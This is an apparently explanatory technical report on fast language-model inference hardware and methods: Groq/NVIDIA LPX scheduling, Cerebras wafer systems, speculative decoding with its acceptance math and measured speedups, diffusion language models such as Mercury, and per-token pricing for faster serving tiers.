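Groq's chips also differ from GPUs in how their work is scheduled. Most processors schedule operations and data transfers while a program is running. For Groq's chips, the compiler, which translates a model into machine instructions, sets the schedule before the model runs. It specifies what every part of every chip will do in each clock cycle.

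NVIDIA says the LPX compiler speeds up communication between chips by reserving time on the connection in advance. A chip sends each result in the cycle when it is ready, and the receiving chip uses it in the cycle when it arrives. On many other systems, one chip requests data, another confirms that the data is available and finds it, and the transfer may then wait for a free connection. With small messages, these steps can take longer than sending the data.

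The compiler also divides the work into 320-byte pieces, so a chip can send part of a multiplication's result while it computes the rest. This overlap makes it worthwhile to split a layer over many chips even for one user. Tom's Hardware reports a delay of 350 nanoseconds between two chips. Shen and colleagues measured 792 nanoseconds for a transfer between GPUs in a GB200 rack, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same steps.

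The plan requires the chips to stay synchronized, so the hardware continually corrects small differences between their clocks. Fixed timing also makes power use predictable. The rack can signal its power regulators to supply current before the chips need it, and the compiler can spread heat evenly over each chip. NVIDIA claims spreading the heat allows 10–11% more performance within the same thermal limit.

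Some work can't be planned this precisely. In a mixture-of-experts model, for instance, the choice of experts depends on each token. GPUs don't run to a fixed timetable either, so when LPX works with them, NVIDIA puts a reprogrammable chip between the two to handle the difference in timing.

### How many chips a model needs

At 8 bits per parameter, a 31-billion-parameter model has 31 gigabytes of weights. Each Groq chip holds 0.5 gigabytes, so the weights fill 62 chips, about a quarter of a rack. A trillion-parameter model needs 2,000 chips at 8 bits or 1,000 at 4 bits. The table gives the minimum hardware to hold the weights alone.

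| Model | Weights | Groq 3 chips | LPX racks | Cerebras wafers | Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 billion parameters, 8 bits | 31 GB | 62 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 trillion, 4 bits | 500 GB | 1,000 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| 1 trillion, 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 2,000 | 8 | 23 | 4 |
| 1.6 trillion, 4 bits | 800 GB | 1,600 | 7 | 19 | 3 |

The KV cache also takes up space. For one user with a context of 131,072 tokens, Llama 3 70B's cache is 42.9 gigabytes, which would fill 86 Groq chips or nearly a whole Cerebras wafer. According to NVIDIA, each tray of eight LPX chips can also have up to 384 gigabytes of ordinary memory, but the chips would read weights stored there more slowly than weights in SRAM.

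Mixture-of-experts models make the shortage of memory worse, because the chips have to store every expert. Chips that store the weights in SRAM already have more bandwidth than they need, so they gain little from reading only the active parameters.

### Cerebras's wafers

Chip makers normally print many chips on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut them apart. Cerebras makes a single processor from almost the whole wafer, so results can travel between cores without leaving it. Its third-generation processor, the WSE-3, has 900,000 small cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM on 46,225 square millimetres of silicon. A 31-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter fits on one wafer with 13 gigabytes to spare.

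For larger models, Cerebras uses pipeline parallelism, which places successive groups of layers on different wafers. Only the small set of numbers representing each token has to pass between wafers.

A wafer reads its layers much faster than a GPU does, so splitting each layer across several wafers would gain little. In the CS-3, the Cerebras system that uses the WSE-3, a transfer between wafers takes about 5 microseconds. A token passing through a pipeline of 20 wafers would therefore spend about 100 microseconds on transfers. If the wafers instead shared every layer of a model such as Llama 3.1 405B, the 378 exchanges needed per token would take about 1,900 microseconds.

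Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, also conclude that pipelining is the only workable method for mixture-of-experts models, because the connections between wafers are too slow to spread a layer's experts over several wafers. In ordinary decoding, while one wafer works on a user's token, the others can't work on that user's next token, so the provider needs many simultaneous requests to keep the whole pipeline busy.

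Those requests fill the memory with KV caches. Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs about 20 wafers with a context of a million tokens, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. The 40-wafer system would draw about a megawatt. They expect customers such as OpenAI to save memory by limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to 256,000 tokens on Cerebras, about a quarter of its normal maximum.

In August 2026 Cerebras announced the CS-4, a rack with three wafers, and planned the first shipments for the same quarter. Each wafer has the same 44 gigabytes of memory as its predecessor but twice the bandwidth, which Cerebras achieved by doubling the clock speed. The faster clock takes nearly twice the power. Direct links reduce the delay between wafers to as little as 2 microseconds.

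Cerebras claims that its new system has up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3, but Xie and colleagues expect performance per watt to improve slightly at best. Doubling both speed and power leaves performance per watt unchanged, so it can't explain a tenfold gain. If the claim is correct, most of the improvement must come from how the new system serves its users, which Cerebras doesn't explain in its announcement.

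ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes two successors to the CS-4 that Cerebras has announced. The company promises up to 10,000 tokens per second per user from the CS-5 in 2027. That leaves 100 microseconds per token if each pass produces one token, and transfers in a 20-wafer pipeline would take 40 of those microseconds at the CS-4's best speed. The later CS-6 will have DRAM, a denser but slower memory, stacked on top of the wafer. This would ease the shortage of memory space, which the CS-4 does not address.

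### Speed records and test conditions

The fastest independently measured result among these systems is a median output speed of 3,431 tokens per second on LPX. Artificial Analysis measured it on 21 August 2026 using Gemma 4 31B, a dense Google model with 31 billion parameters, and prompts of 100,000 tokens. Three days later, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the LPX rack was in full production. Tom's Hardware reports that the next-fastest public service reached 870 tokens per second. Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026) gives 882 and identifies that service as Cerebras.

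| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second | Measured by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis | Private service, one request at a time, 100,000-token prompts |
| LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 3,382 | Artificial Analysis | Same system, 10,000-token prompts |
| Probably CS-3 | Gemma 4 31B | 870 | Artificial Analysis | Public service shared with other customers, 100,000-token prompts |
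| LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 4,767 | NVIDIA | Median on a set of coding questions |
| LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 10,996 | NVIDIA | Conference demonstration |
| CS-4 | GPT-OSS-120B | over 4,400 | Cerebras | Company's own comparison with GPUs |
| Cerebras wafers | GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 750 | Cerebras | Limited preview for selected customers |

LPX had a considerable advantage in the comparison with Cerebras's 870 tokens per second. NVIDIA ran the system in its own data centre, and Artificial Analysis sent it 50 requests one after another, with no other traffic. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that the competing figures came from live commercial services. A Cerebras machine reserved for one request might be much faster than 870 tokens per second, so the fourfold gap doesn't show how much the chips differ in speed.

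Other parts of the test were sound. Artificial Analysis counted every provider's tokens with the same tokenizer. NVIDIA also reports that it and Artificial Analysis both tested the model's output and found no loss of precision or quality.

LPX was about as fast with 100,000-token prompts as with 10,000-token ones. At 3,431 tokens per second, each token takes 291 microseconds. A full rack could read even a 40-gigabyte KV cache in 1 microsecond, so a longer context has little effect as long as the cache fits in memory. NVIDIA expects the speed to hold for contexts of several hundred thousand tokens, but Artificial Analysis tested only these two lengths.

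A full rack would also need less than 1 microsecond to read Gemma's weights, and even less to do the arithmetic at peak speed. Nearly all of the 291 microseconds must therefore go to steps that have to wait for one another, so Groq's precise scheduling matters as much as its fast memory. If the system produces one token per pass, each pass has time for about 830 consecutive transfers between chips at 350 nanoseconds each.

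In NVIDIA's own coding test, the median speed was 4,767 tokens per second, and a fifth of the answers exceeded 5,520. Speculative decoding could explain why the speed varied with the text, since it works best when the next words are easy to predict. NVIDIA doesn't state whether these tests used it.

The figure of 10,996 is much harder to interpret. Igor Arsovski, the NVIDIA vice president who presented it, called it "self-reported". Tom's Hardware treats it as a higher result of the same kind as 3,431, but ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) describes it as the speed at which one rack can decode, so it might be aggregate throughput for several users. It can't count as a single-stream record without the number of users and the prompt length.

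### Results for very large models

Gemma 4 31B is small enough to fit in one LPX rack. Models with a trillion parameters or more are a harder test, and the evidence for them is weaker.

Cerebras has the best evidence for keeping weights in SRAM because its wafers already run GPT-5.6 Sol for some of OpenAI's customers (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*). The companies advertise a maximum of 750 tokens per second, far above the model's standard speed, so the approach evidently works for at least one leading model.

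Xie and colleagues estimate much higher speeds on frontier models, about 2,000 tokens per second per user for the CS-3 and nearly 4,000 for the CS-4. The CS-3 estimate is almost three times the speed OpenAI advertises. OpenAI may be accepting lower speeds to serve more users on each machine, or the analysts may be too optimistic. The CS-4 estimate is still a forecast because no one has timed a large model on that machine.

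For very large models, NVIDIA intends LPX to work alongside Rubin GPUs. The simplest arrangement runs prefill on the GPUs and decode on LPX. Another splits every layer between them during decoding. The GPUs handle attention and keep the KV cache in their large memory, while LPX handles the feedforward blocks, including the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. LPX's SRAM then doesn't have to store the cache, but it must still hold the experts. These usually make up most of such a model, so many LPX chips are still needed.

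Dividing each layer also means data has to travel to LPX and back many times per token. At 400 tokens per second, a model with 80 layers would have 31 microseconds per layer for the computation on both machines and both trips between them.

NVIDIA claims that a 2-trillion-parameter model with 400,000 tokens of cached context runs three to five times as fast on Rubin GPUs with LPX as on Rubin GPUs alone. Tom's Hardware describes these gains as NVIDIA's own measurements, but in its technical account NVIDIA labels the 2-trillion-parameter result a projection, based on a scaled-up version of the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. The projection is much weaker evidence than speeds measured on a running service.

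Cerebras is taking a similar approach with other companies' chips. AMD plans to supply GPU racks for prefill while Cerebras wafers handle decode, and expects the service to be available in the second half of 2026. Xie and colleagues warn that buyers of such systems have to choose the ratio of prefill to decode hardware in advance. An operator with only GPUs can move machines between the two jobs when customers' usage changes.

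### What GPUs can do at low load

Xie and colleagues put the practical speed of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin, at about 100 tokens per second per user on large models, with a theoretical maximum of about 200. Cerebras claims that its CS-4 runs GPT-OSS-120B at 4,400 tokens per second, with an advantage of "up to 30 times" over GPUs, which implies a similar GPU speed of about 147 tokens per second.

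But GPUs can run much faster when they serve few users and the model isn't too demanding. In 2025, Artificial Analysis measured 1,038 tokens per second per user for Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model, on eight Blackwell GPUs. Cerebras's factor of 30 therefore depends heavily on the GPU setup it chose for comparison, which the announcement doesn't describe.

A rough calculation suggests that GPUs could also come closer to LPX on Gemma. It assumes a 31-billion-parameter dense model with 8-bit weights, split across 64 of the GPUs in a GB200 rack, with 60 layers and three exchanges between GPUs per layer. For each token, reading the weights would take about 60 microseconds, and the 180 exchanges would take another 432 at the 2.4 microseconds each that Shen and colleagues measured. That gives about 2,000 tokens per second, with communication taking nearly 90% of the time. Real speeds would be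 lower because the calculation leaves out launch delays, the KV cache and arithmetic.

Xie and colleagues argue that software such as TileRT, which is designed to make GPUs respond faster to individual users, can bring GPUs close to the limit set by HBM but can't match the bandwidth of SRAM. GPUs still have the advantage in total output. ServeTheHome reports, based on NVIDIA's performance curves, that moving more work to LPX raises the speed for each user but lowers the system's overall efficiency.

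### Fixed weights and other transformer chips

The start-up Taalas builds a model's weights permanently into a chip's circuits. These weights can take up less space than weights stored in SRAM because they don't need the circuitry for changing each bit, and the chip never has to load them. The chip still needs rewritable memory for the KV cache, and the size of that memory limits the context length and the number of users it can serve at once.

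The drawback is that new weights require a new chip. Leading developers now release models every few months, so a chip with fixed weights could be out of date soon after it reaches customers. The approach makes more sense for a small model that a company expects to use unchanged for years, such as one that sorts messages or transcribes speech.

Other companies specialise their chips for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, without fixing the weights. Patel and Singh name Etched and d-Matrix among the start-ups designing such chips. Removing circuits that transformers don't need leaves more room for arithmetic, which helps with prefill and large batches. It helps a single user much less if the chip still reads the weights from HBM.

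Patel and Singh consider processing-in-memory the most promising near-term way around slow memory. It puts arithmetic units inside or beside the memory chips, so less data has to travel to the main processor. They expect these chips to work alongside GPUs, as NVIDIA already plans for LPX.

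## Speculative decoding and diffusion models

Producing several tokens in each decode pass reduces the time per token spent reading the weights and communicating between chips. Davies and colleagues expect speeds of 10,000 tokens per second to depend partly on methods of this kind. Speculative decoding supplies an existing model with guesses that take little compute to produce, and the model's output stays statistically the same. Diffusion language models are different models that do not generate tokens one at a time, so their capability has to be tested separately.

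### Drafting and checking

Researchers at Google and DeepMind developed speculative decoding independently. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) described it first, and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) reported the same core idea a few months later. It works because some tokens are much easier to predict than others. For example, even a very small model can usually guess the second half of a standard line of code from the first.

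Each round has four steps:

1. A small draft model writes g tokens, one at a time. The server records the probability q that the draft model gave each of them.
2. The large model processes all g tokens in a single pass. This gives its own probability p for each one, and its probabilities for the token that would follow the last.
3. The server goes through the draft from left to right and keeps each token with probability min(1, p/q).
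4. At the first rejection, the server discards that token and everything after it, then draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q). If it keeps the whole draft, it draws one extra token from the large model's probabilities.

In the second step, as in prefill, the tokens already exist, so the large model can process them in parallel. For a short draft, this takes about as long as producing a single token. According to Chen and colleagues, this is because the chips read the weights and the KV cache once in either case, and the messages between chips stay too small for their size to matter much.

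Every round yields at least one token, so the large model never needs more passes than it would in ordinary decoding. A bad draft wastes only the time spent generating and checking it. In one of Leviathan and colleagues' examples, a 97-million-parameter model produced a 38-token sentence in nine passes, using drafts from a 6-million-parameter model.

### Why the output doesn't change

Suppose the large model gives "tea" a 60% chance of being the next word and "coffee" 40%, while the draft model gives them 80% and 20%. When the draft model proposes "tea", the server keeps it with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75%, so it outputs "tea" 60% of the time overall. The server always keeps "coffee", which accounts for another 20% of cases. In the remaining 20%, it rejects "tea" and replaces it with "coffee", the only word that the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model does. The server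 therefore outputs "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40%, the same as the large model's probabilities.

The general proof follows the same two routes. The server drafts and keeps a token x with probability

q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))

Let a be the sum of min(p, q) over all possible tokens. This is the acceptance rate, and the server rejects the draft token with probability 1 − a. The replacement weights, max(0, p − q), equal p − min(p, q), so they also add up to 1 − a, and dividing them by 1 − a turns them into probabilities. Rejection followed by replacement therefore produces x with probability

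(1 − a) × (p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))) ÷ (1 − a) = p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))

The probabilities of the two routes add up to p(x), the large model's own probability. The same argument applies at every position in the text and for any draft model. A poor draft model only lowers the acceptance rate and slows the system.

The guarantee covers probabilities, so two runs can still produce different words, just as two ordinary runs can. Rounding in the arithmetic also causes small deviations. Chen and colleagues checked the result on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. It scored 45.1% on a set of programming problems with ordinary decoding and 47.0% with speculative decoding, and its scores on news summaries were almost the same with both methods.

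### Tokens per pass

To estimate the speedup, assume that the server keeps every draft token with the same probability a, independently of the others. A round always yields one token. It yields a second if the server keeps the first draft token, which has probability a, and a third if it keeps the first two, which has probability a². Adding these up gives

tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

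If writing one draft token takes a fraction c of the time of a full pass, the round takes 1 + g × c pass-times, and

speedup = tokens per pass ÷ (1 + g × c)

If the acceptance rate is 0.8 and the draft model proposes four tokens, each taking a tenth of the time of a main-model pass, a round yields 3.36 tokens on average in the time of 1.4 passes. This is 2.4 times as fast as ordinary decoding. The next table varies the acceptance rate and draft length but keeps the draft model's time per token at a tenth of a pass.

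| Draft length | Acceptance rate 0.6 | Acceptance rate 0.8 | Acceptance rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1.45× | 1.64× | 1.73× |
| 4 tokens | 1.65× | 2.40× | 2.93× |
| 6 tokens | 1.52× | 2.47× | 3.26× |
| 10 tokens | 1.25× | 2.29× | 3.43× |
| 20 tokens | 0.83× | 1.65× | 2.97× |

Long drafts are inefficient because the draft model spends time writing every token, but the server rarely keeps the last ones. *Fail Fast, Win Big* (2025), whose method uses a diffusion model to write drafts, reports an extreme case in which a conventional drafter wrote a single chain of 50 to 60 tokens and the system ran much more slowly than ordinary decoding. Even if drafting took no time and drafts could be any length, the speedup would be limited to 1 ÷ (1 − a), where a is the acceptance rate. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, that limit is five times.

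Making the draft model larger raises the acceptance rate but also the time per draft token. Leviathan and colleagues tried three draft model sizes with T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, on English-to-German translation. Each draft had seven tokens.

| Draft model | Acceptance rate | Time per draft token, as a share of a full pass | Predicted speedup | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
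| 77 million parameters | 0.75 | 2% | 3.2× | 3.4× |
| 250 million | 0.80 | 4% | 3.3× | 2.8× |
| 800 million | 0.82 | 11% | 2.5× | 1.7× |

The formula's prediction was nearly right for the smallest model and much too optimistic for the largest. Leviathan and colleagues attribute the errors to differences in how well they had optimised the code and to the assumption that acceptances are independent.

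The draft model's shape also matters, because splitting a model across more chips adds communication between them. Chinchilla ran on 16 of Google's TPU chips and took 14.1 milliseconds per token. A standard 7-billion-parameter model was fastest on four chips, at 5 milliseconds per token, and slower on 16. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a wide draft model with 4 billion parameters and only eight layers, which took 1.8 milliseconds per token on the same 16 chips. With drafts of four tokens, Chinchilla's time per token on the programming problems fell to 5.73 milliseconds, which is faster than memory bandwidth allows for ordinary decoding on those chips.

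### Epoch AI's estimates for Llama

Epoch AI modelled the gain from speculative decoding for two Meta models on H100 GPUs with 16-bit weights, using Llama 3 8B as the draft model and an acceptance rate of 0.8. It found rates between 0.7 and 0.9 when it compared Llama models. Its formula for tokens per pass, (1 − a^g) ÷ (1 − a), omits the extra token produced when the whole draft is accepted. In the example with four draft tokens, the formula gives 2.95 tokens instead of 3.36 and a speedup of 2.1 instead of 2.4, so Epoch AI's estimates are slightly low in this respect.

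At a fixed cost per token, Epoch AI puts the speed gain at 66% for Llama 3 70B and 100% for Llama 3.1 405B. Its table of the best-value setups for customers shows a smaller gain for the 70B model, from 69 to 95 tokens per second (38%), at almost the same cost. For the 405B model, speed rises from 35 to 71 tokens per second and cost rises by 12%. The 66% figure may describe a different point on the trade-off between speed and cost.

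The larger model gains more because the same draft model is faster relative to it. A pass of Llama 3 8B takes an estimated 34% as long as a pass of the 70-billion-parameter model and 14% as long as a pass of the 405-billion-parameter model, according to Epoch AI's square-root rule. With the best draft length for each, the standard formula gives speedups of about 1.5 and 2.2, close to the figures in the table.

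### Faster ways to draft

Separate draft models have produced speedups in published tests, but later methods mostly attach the drafter to the large model instead. *Exstill* (2026), a proposal for a new chip, argues that on GPUs the overhead of a standalone draft model outweighs its benefit. Given the published speedups, that is too sweeping as a general rule.

The simplest methods need no draft model. They look for an earlier passage that matches the latest tokens and propose whatever followed it. This takes almost no computation and works well when the output repeats the input, as when editing a file, but it barely speeds up new text. *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) reports that in tests of the 33-billion-parameter model Vicuna, copying from the prompt made one task nearly twice as fast and another only 6% faster.

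Medusa adds several small output layers, called heads, to the large model. Each head predicts a different position ahead, so one pass yields a whole draft. Multi-token prediction uses the same idea, but developers normally train the extra predictors together with the model instead of adding them afterwards. Parallel heads are fast but less accurate, because they predict the third token before the second is known.

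EAGLE still drafts one token at a time, but its small drafter starts from the large model's internal state, which contains far more information than the text alone. On one of the Vicuna tasks, the speedup was 1.79x with a separate draft model, 2.22x with Medusa and 2.81x with the first version of EAGLE. EAGLE-3, from 2025, trains the drafter to write several steps ahead. The large model can also check a tree of alternative continuations in one pass, in case the most likely guess is wrong. EAGLE-3.1 keeps the drafter's internal numbers from growing as the draft gets longer, so acceptance declines more slowly.

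*SpecBlock* (2026) measured the effects of these choices with Llama 3.1 8B on an A100 GPU. A check by the large model took about 37 milliseconds. EAGLE-3 averaged 5.89 accepted tokens but needed seven consecutive drafting steps, which took 31% of the time. Medusa and similar methods spent only 6–9% of the time on drafting and got two to three accepted tokens. *SpecBlock*'s method drafts in two steps and averaged 4.41 accepted tokens. The paper reports that this method beats EAGLE-3 by 8–13%. However, these averages work out to about 100 tokens per second for SpecBlock and 109 for EAGLE-3, so the advantage may be specific to certain tests.

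Diffusion drafters, which appeared in 2025 and 2026, fill in a whole block of draft tokens in one pass. *Bastion* (2026) explains that their drafting time hardly grows with the length of the draft, because most of that time is spent reading the drafter's weights. If drafting 15 tokens took a tenth as long as one pass of the target model and the acceptance rate stayed at 0.8, the speedup would be 4.4, compared with at most 2.47 for the one-at-a-time drafters in the table above at the same rate. In practice, acceptance falls towards the end of a block, partly because the drafter chooses each word independently of the others. For example, it might produce "New Angeles" where either "New York" or "Los Angeles" would fit.

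*DFlash* (2026) reports an average 4.9x speedup with blocks of 16 tokens on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which is 2.4 times the speedup of EAGLE-3 with the same number of candidate tokens. Several follow-up methods turn the diffusion drafter's predictions into a tree, and *Bastion* adjusts the tree to each request and to a time limit. *Ceiling-Clipped Acceptance Histograms Indicate Stranded Speed-up in Block-Diffusion Speculative Decoding* (2026) found that simply enlarging the block made existing drafters slower.

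A practical drawback of all these attached drafters is that a new large model generally needs a new one. *Fail Fast, Win Big* had to train an EAGLE-3 drafter for Qwen2.5 because no public version existed.

### Measured speedups of one method

Published speedups for EAGLE-3 differ by a factor of more than four, even for single requests.

| Reported by | Speedup | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EAGLE-3's developers | up to 6.5× | One user, best case |
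| *AgentSpec* | over 2.5× | Qwen3 8B writing code in vLLM |
| *DFlash* | about 2.0×, implied | Qwen3 models in the Transformers library |
| *Teaching Diffusion to Speculate Left-to-Right* | 1.48× | Llama 3 8B in vLLM, drafter trained from scratch |

*Teaching Diffusion to Speculate Left-to-Right* (2026) gives the fairest comparison between kinds of drafter, because its researchers trained all of them under the same conditions and ran them in vLLM. Their diffusion drafter reached 2.59 times the speed of ordinary decoding. The researchers had an interest in their own method winning, and the EAGLE drafters might have done better with more training. The ranking matches the one in *DFlash*, but the speedup is little more than half of what *DFlash* reported.

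The baseline software probably explains part of that difference. *DFlash* ran its tests in the Transformers library, a general-purpose tool with a lot of overhead per pass. Producing several tokens per pass spreads both that overhead and the memory reads over more tokens, so speculative decoding looks better there than in a well-tuned serving program. In the *SpecBlock* test, the check took 37 milliseconds, whereas an A100 could read the model's weights in about 8.

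Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, ran several of these methods in vLLM and found speedups well below the theoretical maximum. Checking drafts took most of the time. The number of accepted tokens varied widely between datasets, requests and even positions within one response.

### Large batches

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle, so it helps less with large batches, which leave few of them idle. Without it, an H100 can serve about 300 short requests per read of the weights before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. With a draft of four tokens, the large model processes five positions for each request, so the limit falls to about 60 requests. With a tree of 60 candidates, it falls to five.

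Rejected tokens also waste work. With four-token drafts and an acceptance rate of 0.8, the large model does about 49% more arithmetic per delivered token, not counting the draft model's arithmetic. This takes no extra time on an idle machine, but on a busy one it takes capacity from other users.

Speculative decoding can lose its speed advantage as batch size grows. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested this by running a coding agent on Qwen3 8B in vLLM with different maximum batch sizes. With one request at a time, EAGLE-3 was over 2.5 times as fast as ordinary decoding, and SuffixDecoding, which copies from earlier text, was over 1.9 times as fast. Above 32 requests, both were slower than ordinary decoding.

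The number of requests running at once depends on traffic, so a provider doesn't choose it directly. Kong (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, estimates it with Little's law from queueing theory, in which the average number of requests in a system equals the arrival rate times the average time each one stays. If two requests arrive per second and each takes ten seconds, about 20 run at once. Kong then separates work that takes the same time at any load from work that takes longer as load rises. The resulting model matched measurements from vLLM and explains why speedups often shrink as traffic rises.

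Large batches don't always remove the benefit. Epoch AI estimates that good implementations of speculative decoding triple decode throughput at a fixed batch size for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, as long as memory bandwidth is the limit. Total throughput rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because the technique doesn't speed up prefill. Epoch AI also thinks most major providers probably already use it. If so, the default speeds of today's leading models already include most of this gain.

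Speculative decoding saves a lone user fewer memory reads with a mixture-of-experts model than with a dense one, because checking a draft activates more experts than generating a single token does. If Gemma 4 26B-A4B chose its experts at random, checking five tokens would mean reading about 28% of them, compared with 6% for one token. The actual share is probably lower than 28%, because neighbouring tokens are likely to share more experts than they would by chance.

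### Predictable and unpredictable text

The speedup also depends on the text being generated. With speculative decoding, Chinchilla ran 2.46 times as fast on code and 1.92 times as fast on news summaries. Chen and colleagues suggest that code contains more common sequences and breaks into shorter tokens, which are easier to guess. They also used a lower temperature for the code.

Temperature controls how random the model's choices are. At temperature 0 the model always takes its most probable token, so the server keeps a draft token only if it matches. At temperature 1 the model samples from its full range of probabilities, and small disagreements between the two models cause more rejections. For T5-XXL with its smallest draft model, the speedup on translation fell from 3.4 to 2.6 when the temperature rose from 0 to 1. *DFlash*'s average speedup fell from 4.9 to 4.1. But Leviathan and colleagues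 found the same acceptance rate of 0.71 at both temperatures for LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter dialogue model, with a 2-billion-parameter draft model.

Speed also varies within a response, because easy tokens arrive in bursts and hard passages arrive slowly. Longer drafts increase this variation. Chen and colleagues warn that longer drafts can therefore be a poor choice for a service that has to limit its slowest responses, even when they improve average speed.

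Results for reasoning models are mixed. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* tested drafts copied from earlier text on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Total running time fell for all three without loss of accuracy, but throughput dropped considerably and users waited longer for the first visible token.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a block of noise or blank positions and improves it over several passes. In each pass it predicts many positions at once, and it can use the text on both sides of a gap. The technique is standard for generating images. The start-up Inception applies it to text in its Mercury series of models, and The Decoder's *Inception Labs introduces its Mercury Series of diffusion-based LLMs* describes the process as "coarse-to-fine".

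A diffusion model's speed depends on how many passes it needs to complete a block of tokens. A model that completes 32 tokens in eight passes averages four per pass, which makes it four times as fast as a conventional model if their passes take equally long. As with speculative decoding, the extra arithmetic adds little time only while the chips' speed is limited by memory access.

Using fewer passes makes a diffusion model faster but increases the risk of errors like "New Angeles", since the model has to choose more words at once. In speculative decoding, the large model would usually reject such an error, and the accept-or-replace rule would preserve the large model's probabilities. A diffusion model that generates text on its own has no such check. Later passes may repair a bad combination, but they don't guarantee the same output probabilities as a model that generates one word at a time.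 The diffusion model is also trained separately, so there is no particular conventional model that it should match.

Comparing a diffusion model's speed with a conventional model's requires matching their test scores. According to *Text Generation by Diffusion*, Mercury Coder Small generated 737 tokens per second on an H100 in 2025, compared with 207 for Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B. It also outscored Qwen on at least four of six coding tests, so it was 3.6 times as fast at similar or better ability. But DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite, another small conventional model, outscored Mercury Coder on all six.

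The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* compares models more broadly, using total response times and scores on six tests of science, coding, mathematics, following instructions and using tools. The averages below are simple means of those scores.

| Model | Response time | Average score | Tests on which Mercury 2 did better |
|---|---|---|---|
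| Mercury 2 | 1.7 s | 66 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 7.8 s | 52 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 23.4 s | 61 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 22.8 s | 63 | 1, and 1 tie |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 14.4 s | 78 | 1 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the closest match to Mercury 2 in capability, and Mercury 2 responded about 14 times as fast. GPT-5 Mini has a similar average only because it scored poorly on the mathematics test, and it beat Mercury 2 on four of the other five. Gemini 3 Flash was clearly more capable. The times come from Inception, and they depend on how much reasoning each model does as well as how fast it generates text, so they don't isolate the effect of diffusion.

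Independent measurements support Inception's claim about the output speed of Mercury 2. The company advertised 1,009 tokens per second on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), which relays figures from Artificial Analysis, listed 1,075 in June 2026. The next-fastest model in that ranking, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, reached 358. But conventional models can also reach such speeds on GPUs, as Llama 4 Maverick did in 2025.

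### Mercury 3 and Celeris-1

Inception has used its gains mainly to make its models more capable at about the same speed. Its *Introducing Mercury 2.5* claims 1,107 tokens per second and quality comparable to that of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort. According to iXBT Live's *Inception представила Mercury 3*, the company claims 1,068 tokens per second on NVIDIA GPUs for the newer Mercury 3, although the model is more than 40 times as large as the first Mercury. Epoch AI's square-root rule for conventional dense models would predict about a sixfold slowdown from such an increase. Newer GPUs can account for only part of the difference. Inception may also have reduced the number of passes or made the model a mixture of experts.

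TecnoAndroid's *Mercury 3, Inception promette un LLM fino a 8 volte più veloce* reports Inception's claim that Mercury 3 beats GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GLM-5.3 Flash on tests of agent work while running four to eight times as fast. This implies that those conventional models run at roughly 130 to 270 tokens per second. At launch these were only the company's claims, and DonanımHaber's *Inception, GPT-6 Luna'dan 8 kat daha hızlı olduğunu iddia ettiği Mercury 3'ü* advised waiting for independent tests. If the claims are correct, Mercury 3 is a large gain in speed at the capability level of small, cheap models. Inception doesn't claim that it matches leading models such as GPT-6 Astra.

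Celeris-1, released in July 2026, is faster but much less capable. In early figures, it generated about 2,158 tokens per second and scored 12 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, when leading models scored above 50. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)* later listed it at 1,497 tokens per second with a score of 6.3. The lower score may be due to a new edition of the index. Sebastian Raschka, who maintains a gallery of model designs, reports that the index has since reached version 5.0.

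In LLMBase's ranking, K2 Horizon, a model with 375 billion parameters, scored 30.5 and ran at 1,067 tokens per second. Celeris-1 was 40% faster but scored only about a fifth as high. Its speed is less remarkable given that low score, because small conventional models can also be very fast. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, a conventional model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits could reach 2,000 tokens per second on a single B200, although real software is usually much slower.

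## What extra speed costs

A provider can make the same model faster by letting fewer customers share its chips or by running it on faster chips. Customers usually pay more per token for either. According to OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $40 at standard speed in November 2026, $80 in Fast mode and $120 in Ultrafast, the fastest tier. From March 2027, Ultrafast will cost $240, which is 12 times the price of the cheapest option, $20 for jobs sent in bulk for later processing.

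### Batch size and cost

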